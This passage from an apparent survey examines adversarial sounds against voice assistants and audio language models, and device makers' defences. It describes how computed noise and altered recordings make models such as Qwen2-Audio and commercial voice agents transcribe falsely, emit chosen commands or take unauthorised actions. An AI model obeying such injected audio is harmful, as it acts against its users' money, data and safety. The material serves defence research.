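*Real-Time Streamable Generative Speech Restoration with Flow Matching* (Welker, Lay et al., 2025) describes a related model with a total delay of 48 milliseconds. Running its network once per frame takes 282 billion operations per second, compared with 0.3 billion for DeepFilterNet3, a conventional noise-suppression model. A fast desktop processor could manage only one run per frame. A smart speaker has much less computing power, so a manufacturer would probably have to run such a model in the cloud, after wake-word detection.

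The changes that make these models fast may also remove some of their protection. Makarov and colleagues' attack worked better with 15 steps than with 25, and Welker and colleagues' model uses at most five. It draws random noise only at the start, and its later steps are deterministic. For noise suppression, it first passes the recording through an ordinary direct-prediction network and works from that network's output. An attacker could target this first stage, which has no randomness, and let the later steps refine the wrong sentence. This attack is a conjecture, but the results for direct prediction suggest that the first stage would be the easier target.

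## Background noise aimed at the speech model behind the wake word

An Echo can detect "Alexa" correctly and still fail to carry out the command that follows because of background noise. Interpreting the command is harder than detecting the wake word, since a request can contain any words. Interfering sound can make the speech model transcribe the request incorrectly, return an empty transcript or output words that nobody spoke. Researchers have blocked commands on a Google speaker and an Echo using ordinary recorded sound. The other studies below used computed sounds against speech models outside home assistants.

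### Talking over a command

In *BiasHacker* (2022), Walker, McClaran and colleagues played other people's speech over the command "hang up". They chose this command because a failed "hang up" leaves a call open, so the person at the other end can keep listening or give the device commands.

The researchers mixed a recorded talk, a song and white noise into what they call chatter. They had found that the devices filtered out steady noise but not speech or music, although the paper gives no figures for this. That fits how noise suppression works, but a speech recogniser trained on steady noise might also recognise speech over it without a filter.

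The researchers made three types of chatter, one with an American man's voice, one with a Nigerian woman's and one with a Korean woman's, and cut three one-second clips from each. For the victims, they used 22 synthetic voices from Google's text-to-speech software, with American, Australian, British, German and Korean accents. The command and the chatter came from loudspeakers on opposite sides of the device, each half a metre away. A researcher started the chatter by hand so that it covered the command but not the wake word. They tested each combination of voice and clip ten times, for a total of 1,980 attempts per device at each volume.

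The command always played at 70 dB. Chatter at 50 dB never disrupted it, and chatter at 70 dB always did. At 60 dB, the results depended on the device and the voices. The table shows the average share of commands that failed, counting only cases in which the chatter had some effect, so the rates across all voices were lower.

| Device | American man's chatter | Nigerian woman's chatter | Korean woman's chatter |
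|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home Mini | 53% | 25% | 24% |
| Echo Dot (second generation) | 27% | 19% | 16% |

The Google device never failed with an American voice, but some clips blocked Australian, German and Korean voices every time. The Echo failed only with female voices, in every accent but most often American.

The failures at 70 dB contrast with the adversarial music study, in which ordinary guitar music as loud as the speech hardly ever stopped an Echo from detecting its wake word. The two experiments used different devices and sounds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that everyday sound too quiet to stop a device from detecting "Alexa" can still make a command fail.

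### Bias or ordinary masking

Walker and colleagues argue that speech recognisers are biased towards the kinds of voices they were trained on most, so a device will transcribe an American man on the television instead of a woman with a foreign accent. They found that the devices worked less well for some synthetic voices than for others in noise. The evidence that the chatter worked because of this bias is weaker.

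The paper's examples of the Google device's mistakes include "King Kong", "Ping Golf" and "Hangover". These sound more like distorted versions of "hang up" than words from the talk or the song, which should have appeared if the device had transcribed the chatter. The researchers also suggest that male commands still worked on the Echo because noise masks their lower frequencies less. This would explain the result even if the device did not favor any speaker.

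Each type of chatter also came from just one talk and one song. The American man's clips may have worked better because they had more energy at the frequencies of "hang up", or fewer pauses. Playing the same clips backwards would have been a useful control, because it keeps their frequencies but removes the words.

Another problem is that the "Korean" and "German" commands came from voices designed for those languages, which may pronounce English differently from real people with those accents. Google also made all the voices, so its recogniser may have had an advantage with the American ones, though this is a guess.

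Even so, the experiment is the only one here on real home assistants, and it required no knowledge of their models. An attacker would have to start a one-second clip just after the wake word or play chatter continuously. A television left on at that volume might have the same effect by accident. The Google device's owner would often notice, because it tended to answer the wrong question. The Echo gave no response, so someone who asked it to lock the door and walked away might not realise it had failed.

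### A quiet sound that ends the transcript early

Whisper, OpenAI's downloadable speech recogniser, writes a transcript one piece at a time and stops when it produces a marker meaning that the text is finished. In 2024, Raina and colleagues found that a short computed sound before the speech could make Whisper produce this marker immediately, leaving the transcript empty. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried to make this sound quieter and shorter. The calculation is:

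maximise over a:  Σᵢ log P( first piece = end marker | a followed by xᵢ ),  with |a| ≤ ε

Here a is the sound, xᵢ is one of 500 training recordings and ε is the largest value any sample of a may take. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to compute a universal perturbation hidden under speech. This one is probably easier to find, because it comes before the speech and the desired output is always the same.

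Raina and colleagues recommended an ε of 0.02 of full scale and a length of 0.64 seconds. Wong and Shen found that an ε of 0.005, which is 12 dB quieter, still produced almost entirely empty transcripts on Whisper's "tiny" and "small" models, while random noise of the same length never did.

They then relaxed the goal to partial suppression, in which the transcript may contain a few words before it stops:

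maximise over a:  Σᵢ (1/T) · Σₜ log P( piece t = end marker | a followed by xᵢ, earlier pieces )

The inner sum covers the first T pieces of the transcript. The table shows the share of transcripts that were empty with a 0.64-second sound.

| Limit ε | Tiny, complete suppression | Tiny, partial suppression | Small, complete suppression | Small, partial suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 4.1% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
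| 0.0025 | 74.2% | 43.2% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 96.4% | 97.9% | 4.0% |

Wong and Shen call the evidence for partial suppression promising, but these results only weakly support that. Partial suppression aims mainly to shorten transcripts rather than empty them, yet at a limit of 0.0025 it cut the tiny model's average transcript from about 122 characters to only 71, while the original goal cut it to 32. On the small model, the search for a partially suppressing sound never converged.

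Their main evidence is the tiny model's word error rate, which reached 0.97 at a limit of 0.00125. At that limit, the average transcript was still 110 characters long, and a standard measure of overlap with the correct text had fallen only from 0.65 to 0.56, so most transcripts were probably fairly intact. Many extra words in the transcripts of a few very short recordings could have raised the average error rate.

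Partial suppression did better than complete suppression with shorter sounds. At 0.3 seconds, it emptied 87.6% of the tiny model's transcripts, compared with 37.6%. However, two runs of complete suppression with identical settings at 0.4 seconds emptied 80.4% and 99.5%, so a single result is not very reliable.

Both versions would be hard to use against a home assistant. Wong and Shen added the sounds to digital files, and neither sound affected the other size of model. The sounds also worked best at the beginning of the recording. When inserted half a second in, they left 8.2% of the small model's transcripts and 0.5% of the tiny model's empty. The audio that an Echo sends to the cloud begins a fraction of a second before the wake word, so an attacker would have to play the sound just before the owner spoke.

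### Filtering out the highest frequencies

Wong and Shen also tested a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above a chosen cutoff. Their recordings contained frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. With a 7,000 Hz cutoff, the tiny model's share of empty transcripts fell from 100% to 35%. The filter hardly changed the error rate on normal speech, which makes it an attractive defence.

But lower cutoffs gave less protection. At 5,500 Hz, 68.5% of transcripts were empty, even though that filter removes nearly everything the 7,000 Hz filter does, and more. So the benefit can't come simply from removing high-frequency energy. The filter might disrupt how different parts of the sound work together, but the researchers offer no tested explanation.

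The sound was computed without accounting for the filter. An attacker who expected a filter could include it in the calculation and use only frequencies that pass through it. Mu-law compression, a telephone method that stores samples with less precision, did not weaken the attack.

### Noise that a language model turns into words

Newer voice systems can pass sound directly to an audio language model, which takes in audio and text and writes a reply. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model of this kind from Alibaba. The model has an audio encoder based on Whisper and a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

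They first computed noise that made the model write a chosen phrase, by minimising its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p( tᵢ | x, earlier words ) )

Here x is the noise and t₁ to tₙ are the pieces of the target phrase. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every piece a probability of 0.5, and 1 if it gives every piece a probability of 1.

One target was the greeting "Hey Qwen" alone. The other two followed it with a request, one to delete the user's calendar events and one to send money to someone. On digital files, the attack succeeded every time with noise lasting two or four seconds and limited to 0.01 or 0.1 of full scale. The model received only the noise, with no speech or written instruction. The ten trials for each setting were random replies to the same noise, so they give little idea of how often newly computed noise would work.

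To test the attack over the air, Sadasivan and colleagues played four seconds of noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise computed without accounting for playback and recording never worked. Shifting it in time and adding random noise during the calculation didn't help. Combining time shifts with random removal of frequency bands raised the success rate to 70%, and adding random noise as well raised it to 100%. The researchers don't report the volume or the distance between the devices.

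An attack counted as successful if the model's reply contained the target phrase, such as "Hey Qwen" or "send money to X", so the results don't show that the noise would wake an assistant or make it send money. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out wake-word detection and password checks. The attack would be more direct against a system that searches a transcript for its wake phrase, as the meeting agent described earlier does when its detectors miss "hey agent".

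### Noise that spoils the user's request

Sadasivan and colleagues also computed noise to play while a person is speaking. It makes the encoder's output as different as possible from its output for the clean speech:

maximise over δ:  ‖ E(x + δ) − E(x) ‖,  with |δ| ≤ ε

E is the encoder, x the speech and δ the noise. The calculation doesn't involve the language model, which makes it much faster. At each step, the program ignores a random half of the encoder's output values, so the search can't concentrate on just a few of them.

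The noise was computed using 100 speech clips and tested on 2,000, with the model instructed to transcribe. Word error rates were measured against the model's own transcripts of the clean speech. At a noise limit of 0.1, the error rate was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for random noise. At 0.01, the rates were 0.28 and 0.21, so the quieter noise had little advantage over random noise.

The computed noise may work better than random noise partly because it is louder. Random noise spread evenly between −ε and ε has an average power of ε²/3, while computed noise that stays at ±ε has a power of ε², or 4.8 dB more. The researchers call the noise stealthy but report no listening test, and at a tenth of full scale people would probably hear it easily.

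The researchers recorded 25 clips over the air with the noise and generated four replies to each. The average perplexity of the replies was about 14 with computed noise, 3 with random noise and 1 with no added noise. Adding "Ignore background noise in the input audios" to the model's instructions lowered the perplexity with computed noise only to 12. High perplexity means that the model assigned low probability to its words, which often accompanies mistakes, but the researchers give no word error rate for these recordings.

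They tested defences only against the noise that produces "Hey Qwen". Changing the sampling rate by 20% stopped the attack on the iPhone recording, but not on the original file. Noise reduction worked only at full strength. EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, blocked the recorded attack at every setting. They did not measure how well the model understood ordinary speech with these defences in place, and an attacker could account for the defence when computing the noise. The failure after a small change in sampling rate also suggests that the noise might not work in a different room or with a different microphone.

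### Commercial voice agents

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to commercial systems in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They altered recordings that a user might give an assistant, such as a song or a meeting, to make the assistant follow the attacker's instructions. The changes resemble room reverberation, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

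The attack worked on 13 open models, though poorly on one. Chen, Wang and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The agents replied that they couldn't hear the audio, or that it was empty, in 57% to 97% of trials. They carried out unauthorised actions, such as searching the web or downloading a file, in 41% to 65% of trials.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for new recordings, because the researchers used only recordings that had already fooled an open model. For two of the agents, this was an open version of the agent's own model, and for the third it was a smaller model with the same audio encoder. The researchers sent the agents digital files and left tests on smart speakers to future work. The method also filters an existing recording, and an attacker can't filter a person's live voice. An attacker could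 play altered music in the room instead, but nobody appears to have tried this against these agents.

### What the attacker needs

| Study | Target | Access to the model | What the attacker must control | Over the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | Google Home Mini and Echo Dot | None | About a second of sound during the command | Yes |
| Wong and Shen | Two open Whisper models | Full | The beginning of the recording | No |
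| Sadasivan and colleagues, chosen phrase | Open Qwen2-Audio | Full | Several seconds without speech | Yes, laptop to phone |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, degraded replies | Open Qwen2-Audio | Full | Noise while the user speaks | Yes, laptop to phone |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 open models and three commercial agents | Full, or a closely related open model | A recording that reaches the assistant | No |

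The attack on home assistants is also the crudest, since it can block a command but can't choose what the device does, and it requires chatter that everyone in the room can hear. The computed attacks give the attacker more control, but they depend on the manufacturer using an open model or one closely related to it. A private model would be harder to attack, because Wong and Shen's sound didn't transfer even between two sizes of Whisper.

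### Whether the newest assistants still need a wake word

Amazon's assistant still uses a wake-word detector. Alexa+, the version based on large language models, is now free for Prime members on Echo Show and Dot devices, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a system that sends each request to a suitable model, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon promotes the chip in its Echos for Alexa+ as an improvement to wake-word detection, and the large models run after that detection step. Google's speaker keeps its microphone open only briefly after a reply, which suggests a similar arrangement.

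However, the wake word now protects less of the conversation. A Japanese news report, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), includes a transcript of Amazon's October demonstration. The presenter said "Alexa" when asking what to pack for a mountain hike. She then asked for rainwear recommendations, had one product added to her cart and requested a restaurant booking, all without repeating the wake word.

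During such a conversation, another model has to detect which speech is meant for the device. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* cites an earlier detector for this task with an equal error rate of 5.2%. If a television produced 500 sentences an hour, that detector would mistake about 26 of them for requests. That error rate may be tolerable when the device listens for only a few seconds after a reply, but hardly when it listens all day.

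*Selective Attention System (SAS)* cites work by Rudovic and colleagues on follow-up conversations, in which taking the user's previous request into account reduced false alarms by 20 to 40%. The paper's own system also uses the recent conversation and could replace the wake word entirely. In the company's tests with several people talking, 89% of the speech the system accepted from audio alone was meant for the device, and it caught 83% of real requests. The tests deliberately included ambiguous remarks such as "turn that on", so the system might do better in an ordinary home.

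A single large model could also detect the wake phrase, decide whether speech is meant for the assistant and transcribe it. *SELMA* (2025), by Wagner and colleagues, describes such a model with about 8 billion parameters. That is roughly 8,000 times the size of the Amazon detector described at the beginning, so a smart speaker could hardly run it all day. A manufacturer would have to stream all the sound in the home to a server or use a small detector to decide when to start the large model.

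### Listening without a separate detector

Removing the wake-word detector would make adversarial music like the 2019 example pointless, because there would be no small model for it to block. But sound from the television or the street would then reach the large model, or whatever filter replaced the detector, at any time, so a noise like Sadasivan and colleagues' would no longer have to arrive just after somebody said "Alexa".

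The wake-word detector is only a modest barrier to someone who wants to issue commands, since anyone can play a recording of "Alexa" before the noise. But an owner who is at home can hear the recording and see the device light up. If no wake word were needed, computed noise could trigger commands without either warning.

The attack may be less effective on long recordings. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, a small open model responded that it heard nothing in 97% of trials, compared with 58% when they altered 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording. Altering 30 seconds of the longer recording raised the rate to 89%. An assistant that kept several minutes of household sound in memory might therefore be somewhat harder to attack, but an attacker could play more noise.

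Using the conversation as context might create another weakness. If a device is more likely to accept a remark after a recent request, an attacker could play one harmless request to make it accept the next sound. Background speech that resembled a conversation between people might make the device ignore its owner. Nobody appears to have tested either conjecture.

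## What device makers can do

Device makers can add defences at every stage, from the microphones to the assistant's reply. Some prevent missed wake words, while others only stop false wake-ups. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of them against adversarial music on a commercial speaker, so the evidence comes from tests with open models and ordinary noise.

### Cancelling sound from one direction

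A device with two microphones can cancel a sound from one direction. If music reaches the first microphone τ seconds before the second, the device delays the first signal by τ and subtracts the second:

output(t) = m₁(t − τ) − m₂(t)

A device with two microphones can remove music coming from one direction by delaying one signal until the music matches in both, then subtracting one from the other. A voice from another direction has a different lag between the microphones, so much of it remains. With N microphones, a device can cancel sound from up to N − 1 directions at each frequency while preserving sound from the talker's direction. Each strong reflection from a wall counts as another direction to cancel.

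The noise canceller on Yandex's seven-microphone speaker, described earlier, has the best results and should work well against an attack that plays music in a loop. It prevented nearly all missed wake words in the laboratory, but on customers' recordings it helped only when the detector also received the original signal.

However, the Echo that Li and colleagues attacked in 2019 also had seven microphones, and it missed most wake words even when the music and the talker were on opposite sides. An attacker who expected this defence could put the loudspeaker near the owner's usual seat or use several loudspeakers.

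### Altering the audio before recognition

A computed perturbation often depends on fine details of the sound, so a small change to the audio can disrupt it. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, use this to detect attacks on speech recognisers. Their system transcribes the original audio and an altered copy, then compares the two transcripts:

character error rate = edits needed to turn one transcript into the other ÷ length of the longer one

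If the original audio is transcribed as "open the door" and the copy as "lock the door", the transcripts differ by four edits over 13 characters, a rate of 0.31. The system reports an attack when the rate exceeds a threshold.

Hussain and colleagues tried five ways of altering the audio. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, storing each sample with only 6 bits, and filtering out low and high frequencies. The fourth, linear predictive coding, describes each 25 milliseconds of speech by a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then rebuilds the sound by passing random noise through that filter. The fifth reduces the audio to a mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as people perceive pitch. It discards the exact timing of the waves and estimates a new waveform.

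The tests used 100 recordings, with the perturbations added digitally. An informed attacker then looked for perturbations that produced the chosen sentence from both the original and the altered copy. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Alteration | Accuracy, chosen-sentence attack | Accuracy, universal perturbation | Accuracy, informed attacker | Perturbation peak that defeated it | Added time |
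|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 88% | 50% | 342 | 0.15 s |
| 6-bit samples | 98.5% | 88% | 50% | 215 | 0.001 s |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 86% | 50% | 92 | 0.04 s |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 83% | 86% | 2,167 | 0.78 s |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 92% | 95.5% | 2,461 | 0.57 s |

The peaks are on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 32,768, and an undefended recogniser failed at an average peak of 81. In the fourth column, the informed attacker was limited to a peak of 500. Defeating the mel spectrogram took a perturbation only 15 dB below the speech at its peak, which people would easily hear. This result is useful against hidden commands but less useful against adversarial music, which doesn't need to be hidden. The low-pass filter and audio compression described in the previous section remain untested against an attacker who expects them.

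WaveGuard also has to transcribe everything twice, so it should run in the cloud. If it were used to detect attacks on the wake word, it would miss any music that suppressed "Alexa" in both the original and the transformed audio. A device could instead wake if it detected the wake word in either version. It would then catch some wake words it would otherwise miss, but it would also wake whenever either version produced a false detection.

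*SpotOn*, by Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen, applies the alteration to all audio entering a keyword detector, so the detector classifies only the altered version. The detector is a transformer, a network that weighs different parts of its input against one another. Under a white-box attack, it recognised the correct keyword 10% of the time without the mel spectrogram and 91% with it. Its accuracy on ordinary speech stayed above 95%, but the accuracy of several other networks dropped from around 90% to around 80%. The attack does not seem to have been designed with the alteration in mind, so an attacker who knew about it would probably do better.

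This requires substantial computation for a device that listens all day. Jabbeen and colleagues shrank their model from 28 to 3.3 MB, but the complete system still needed 800 milliseconds to process each second of audio on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small four-core computer. Because the system collects audio in one-second blocks, it could respond 1.8 seconds after someone started to speak. By comparison, *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes an Echo whose wake-word model was under 2 MB and already used about half the processor's time.

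A smaller change is to give the detector different features. Kavalerov and colleagues found that a network modelled on the auditory cortex was harder to attack than an ordinary one. Its 48 fixed filters respond to how speech changes over time and frequency. At one false alarm in ten hours, it missed 10% of wake words, compared with 7% for the ordinary network. At one false alarm an hour, both missed 5%.

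### Randomised smoothing

White noise partly protected the noise-suppression models described earlier. Randomised smoothing goes further by adding fresh noise to many copies of the audio, classifying each copy and taking the most common answer. It then provides a mathematical guarantee:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the added noise, and p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that give the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts this share into standard deviations, so 0.84 becomes 1 and 0.9993 becomes 3.2. A perturbation cannot change the answer if its total size (the square root of its summed squares) is below R.

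Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, tested randomized smoothing on one-second recordings of spoken keywords, using 10,000 noisy copies for each guarantee. At their highest noise setting, the system classified 92.1% of recordings correctly with a guarantee against perturbations of some size. The median guarantee covered only perturbations at least 66 dB quieter than the recording, or at most about one four-millionth of its power. The adversarial music still worked at 40 dBA against speech at about 70 dBA, but it was only about 30 dB quieter than the speech, far too loud for this guarantee to cover.

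Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, because the guaranteed perturbation is always about 32 dB quieter than the added noise. A second of audio has 16,000 samples, so the added noise has a total size of about 126σ, while the median R is 3.2σ. To cover music 30 dB below the speech, the device would have to add noise about 2 dB louder than the speech, and the detector would then miss many wake words.

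Ten times as many copies would extend the guarantee by only 1.5 dB, because the median R is already what the formula gives when all 10,000 copies agree. A small device can't run its detector thousands of times a second. The method might suit a check in the cloud, but an attacker would play something louder than the guarantee covers. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) reports that repairing the audio with a diffusion model first gives up to 20% higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training on spoken commands.

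### Training the detector on computed sounds

Adversarial training does not slow the device, because all the extra work happens before the device is sold. To optimize the min-max objective given earlier, the training program alternates between finding the permitted perturbation that most increases the detector's error on a recording and adjusting the detector's weights to reduce that error.

Suppose a toy detector computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, from two features of a recording, with weights of 1 and 2. It then calculates the probability of the wake word as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). A recording of "Alexa" with features 1.0 and 0.2 has a score of 1.4 and a probability of 0.80. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.3 lowers the probability most by reducing the features to 0.7 and −0.1. The score drops to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62.

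With a step size of 1, the update adds (1 − probability) times the altered features to the weights:

w₁ = 1 + 0.38 · 0.7 = 1.26
w₂ = 2 + 0.38 · (−0.1) = 1.96

The probability for the attacked recording rises to 0.67. Ordinary training on the clean recording would have increased both weights. Adversarial training reduces the second weight because its feature is small enough for the attacker to reverse.

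Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) used this approach at Meta to train a detector for four phrases, such as "play music", in *Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples For Robust Small-footprint Keyword Spotting*. They computed each perturbation in eight steps of projected gradient descent and trained on the clean and altered recordings together. Their best method also keeps separate normalisation settings for clean speech, noisy speech and each kind of adversarial example. The table shows false rejects at a false-accept rate of 1%.

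| Training | Speech 20 dB above noise | Speech 10 dB above noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 9.03% | 13.59% |
| Added noise and distorted spectrograms | 6.28% | 11.98% |
| The same, plus computed perturbations | 6.20% | 10.04% |
| The same, with separate normalisation | 4.98% | 7.15% |

These results are good for ordinary noise of kinds absent from the detector's training, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the detector under attack. The finished detector also uses only the settings learned from clean speech, which may make it less robust to adversarial sounds than its training suggests. Device makers could instead add a training penalty for sensitivity to small changes in the input. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021) describes this as more effective for distant, noisy speech than retraining on adversarial examples.

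Adversarial training usually lowers average accuracy on ordinary speech, according to *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025). A device maker would have to check whether this makes devices miss more wake words in quiet rooms.

The protection also depends on which sounds the maker uses in training. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) studies detectors of synthetic speech attacked with filters that strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Training on computed noise didn't protect the detectors against filters on real-world recordings. Training on the worst filters lowered the equal error rate under attack from 37.2% to 27.8%, while training on random filters barely lowered it. In a separate test, worst-case training lowered the error under attack from 14.0% to 6.9% but raised the error on unaltered recordings by 1.1 to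 3.8 percentage points.

A model trained to resist only adversarial plucked notes might remain vulnerable to drums or a humming voice. It would make sense to generate several kinds of adversarial sound, pass them through simulated rooms, and keep some kinds out of training for testing.

### Retraining on failures

Engineers can search for whole sounds that fool the finished detector instead of computing small perturbations. *FakeWake* (2021) presents a program that generates words resembling a wake word and tries them on voice assistants. It found 965 words that woke one of eight popular English and Chinese assistants. The researchers then made an open-source detector more resistant to such words by retraining it on them. They couldn't retrain the commercial detectors.

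Two years later, *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* still found generated words that woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time, and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time. Those words sounded so much like the real wake words that a person might also have confused them. No detector can reject every such word without also rejecting the way some owners pronounce the real one.

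Finding near-misses of the keyword to train on can take little effort. *GraphemeAug* (Zhang, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) inserts, deletes or replaces letters in the keyword and turns the results into audio with a speech synthesiser. Training on these examples improved the paper's main measure of accuracy by 61% on synthetic near-misses, without making the detector worse on real keywords or background sound.

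These measures all reduce false accepts. To reduce missed wake words, a manufacturer would search for sounds that stop the detector from recognizing the wake word, play them beside the device and add the recordings to the training set, labeled "wake word present". An attacker could then search for a new sound that defeats the retrained model, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the search for every version.

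### Checks after detection

Amazon's cloud check is an example of second-stage verification. In *Building a Robust Word-Level Wakeword Verification Network*, Kumar, Rodehorst and colleagues describe a model for this task that examines just under two seconds of sound. At the same false-reject rate, it produced 54.6% fewer false alarms than an older two-stage system when the device had located the wake word accurately, and 59.9% fewer when it hadn't. When the location was inaccurate, leaving out the half second of sound before the estimated start of the word raised false alarms by 75.3%.

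The limits of such a check follow from simple multiplication:

chance of a response = chance of detection · chance of passing the check

If adversarial music reduces detection to 20% and the verifier passes 95% of real wake words, the assistant responds to 19% of wake words. Even a perfect verifier can't raise that above 20%. But a verifier can reduce false activations. If television audio triggers the detector once an hour and the verifier passes 5% of those triggers, the assistant responds wrongly once every 20 hours on average.

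A verifier can indirectly reduce missed wake words. Because it catches false alarms, the manufacturer can lower the first detector's threshold. This would recover wake words that scored just below the old threshold, though the device would send more private speech to the cloud. A lower threshold wouldn't help if the music had pushed the wake word's score close to zero.

The check can also reject genuine requests. *An Audio-Based Wakeword-Independent Verification System*, by Wang, Kumar and colleagues, describes a verifier that ignores the wake word and judges only the half second of audio on either side. It did about as well on new wake words as models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 examples of them. Many of the requests it wrongly rejected had a long pause after the wake word, or had other people's speech or media in the background. The researchers saw this pattern in a sample of errors and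 didn't measure it, but it suggests that an attacker could play talk radio to make this kind of verifier reject the owner's requests.

*Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) proposes a further check that runs after speech recognition. Fingerprints catch known advertisements, and self-wake suppression catches the device's own playback, as described earlier.

Live-speech detection looks for signs that a sound came from a loudspeaker, such as missing low frequencies or the distortion of a small speaker. It could block Burger King's advertisement in any voice, without needing a stored copy of the ad. The deepfake detectors above perform a related task, but they look for synthetic speech, so a recording of a real person might pass. Their errors under attack suggest that a filter can hide some of the evidence. Live-speech detection would also block people who speak through a communication aid, unless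 the owner could register the aid's voice.

Ensembles combine several models. If they only vote on audio that the first detector has accepted, they can't recover wake words it missed, which is a limit of any verifier. Two detectors can recover some missed wake words if both run continuously and either can wake the device. If each independently missed 10% of wake words, both would miss only 1%, but the pair would need twice the computing and could produce up to twice the false accepts.

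An attack makes different models' errors far from independent. Jabbeen and colleagues averaged the outputs of seven keyword models and let the attacker optimise against the average. The ensemble recognised only 13% of the attacked words, within the range of the individual models' results. Attackers can also target several models at once, which improved attacks on unfamiliar speaker-identification models by an average of 14.5% in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025).

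### Another way to reach the assistant

A button that opens the microphone bypasses the wake-word detector, so adversarial music can't block it, though the music could still interfere with the spoken request that follows. Typing the request in a phone app avoids sound altogether. Neither option helps much for people who can't reach the speaker or use a phone, who are often the ones who depend most on a voice assistant.

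The device could also warn the owner about persistent interference. It might occasionally take 20 stored recordings of "Alexa", mix them digitally with what the microphones are picking up, and run the detector on the results without playing anything aloud. If the detector normally misses 8% of wake words and the errors are independent, it would miss ten or more of the 20 only about once in a million tests. If it did miss that many, the device could switch on a coloured light and send a message to the owner's phone.

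Nobody appears to have tried this proposed self-test. It wouldn't need to recognise the type of attack, and a warning during a loud party would also be correct. On the Echo in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, testing 20 one-second recordings every five minutes would take about 3% of the processor's time. An attacker could avoid the warning with a jammer that makes a sound only when someone says "Alexa", since the test would never set off the jammer.

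An assistant can limit the damage from false commands by asking the owner to approve requests on a phone before it unlocks a door or spends money. A spoken "yes" isn't enough, because Esposito and colleagues' recordings included one. Asking for approval doesn't help when the assistant never receives a command. For important commands such as locking a door, the assistant should therefore report success, so that the owner learns to treat silence as failure.

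More frequent updates would shorten the time an attack keeps working. Li and colleagues chose to attack the wake-word detector partly because Amazon changed it less often than the cloud models. A 2 MB model is quick to send, but the manufacturer has to test it on every supported device. An attacker who has the same device can also compute a new melody after each update.

Manufacturers could also give every device a different model. Jabbeen and colleagues did this by shuffling the sound features according to a secret key. Each model took about 26 minutes to train. Perturbations computed by querying one model rarely fooled the others. White-box perturbations, which are computed with access to a model's internals, still transferred to the other models, which recognised only 15 to 31% of the attacked words.

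Their system also stops answering when it receives a series of nearly identical sounds, as happens when an attacker refines a perturbation by trial and error. It recognised 99% of these attacks after an average of five queries. Li and colleagues' method would avoid detection, because they computed their music on a stand-in for the Echo and didn't need to query the Echo itself until the music was finished.

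### A release test for the worst sound

An average over ordinary noise can hide failures under adversarial audio. For example, a report on the 2019 Echo that covered only popular guitar music would have given a false-reject rate of about 1% and missed the device's failure during the computed melody.

Before releasing a detector, a manufacturer could publish both its average and its worst test results. The test needs stated limits on the attacker, such as a sound no louder than the speech and a search of no more than 1,000 hours of computing. The manufacturer has the detector's weights, so it can run a stronger search than outsiders can. The search should include several kinds of sound, such as notes, noise and altered speech.

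The search should also simulate how loudspeakers and rooms change the sound, because a test without this step could make a detector seem safer than it is. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, perturbations consistently became weaker when played through a loudspeaker. Training the attack with a neural network that imitates playback raised its success rate by 18%, to 75.8%, against one speaker-identification model.

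Some detectors also resist an attack only because their gradients are misleading, as may have happened with Full-SubNet+. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* checks for this by also trying perturbations computed on another model. If those work better than perturbations computed on the detector itself, the search on the detector has probably failed.

Engineers need to make the final measurements over the air, with real people in several rooms. Picking the worst result from many short tests exaggerates the problem. If a detector misses 8% of wake words whatever is playing, and engineers try 100 sounds ten times each, at least one sound will almost certainly coincide with three or more misses by chance. They should pick the worst sounds in a first round, then measure them again with different people speaking.

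The published result would then give the false-reject rate in quiet, averaged over ordinary noise, and under the worst sound found, each at the same false-accept rate and with a margin of error. It should also include results for the controls discussed earlier, ordinary music at the same volume and the worst melody with its notes shuffled. The test can't prove that no worse sound exists, but buyers and regulators could use it to compare models.

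### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to consider some of these risks. It lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes among its "important products". Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

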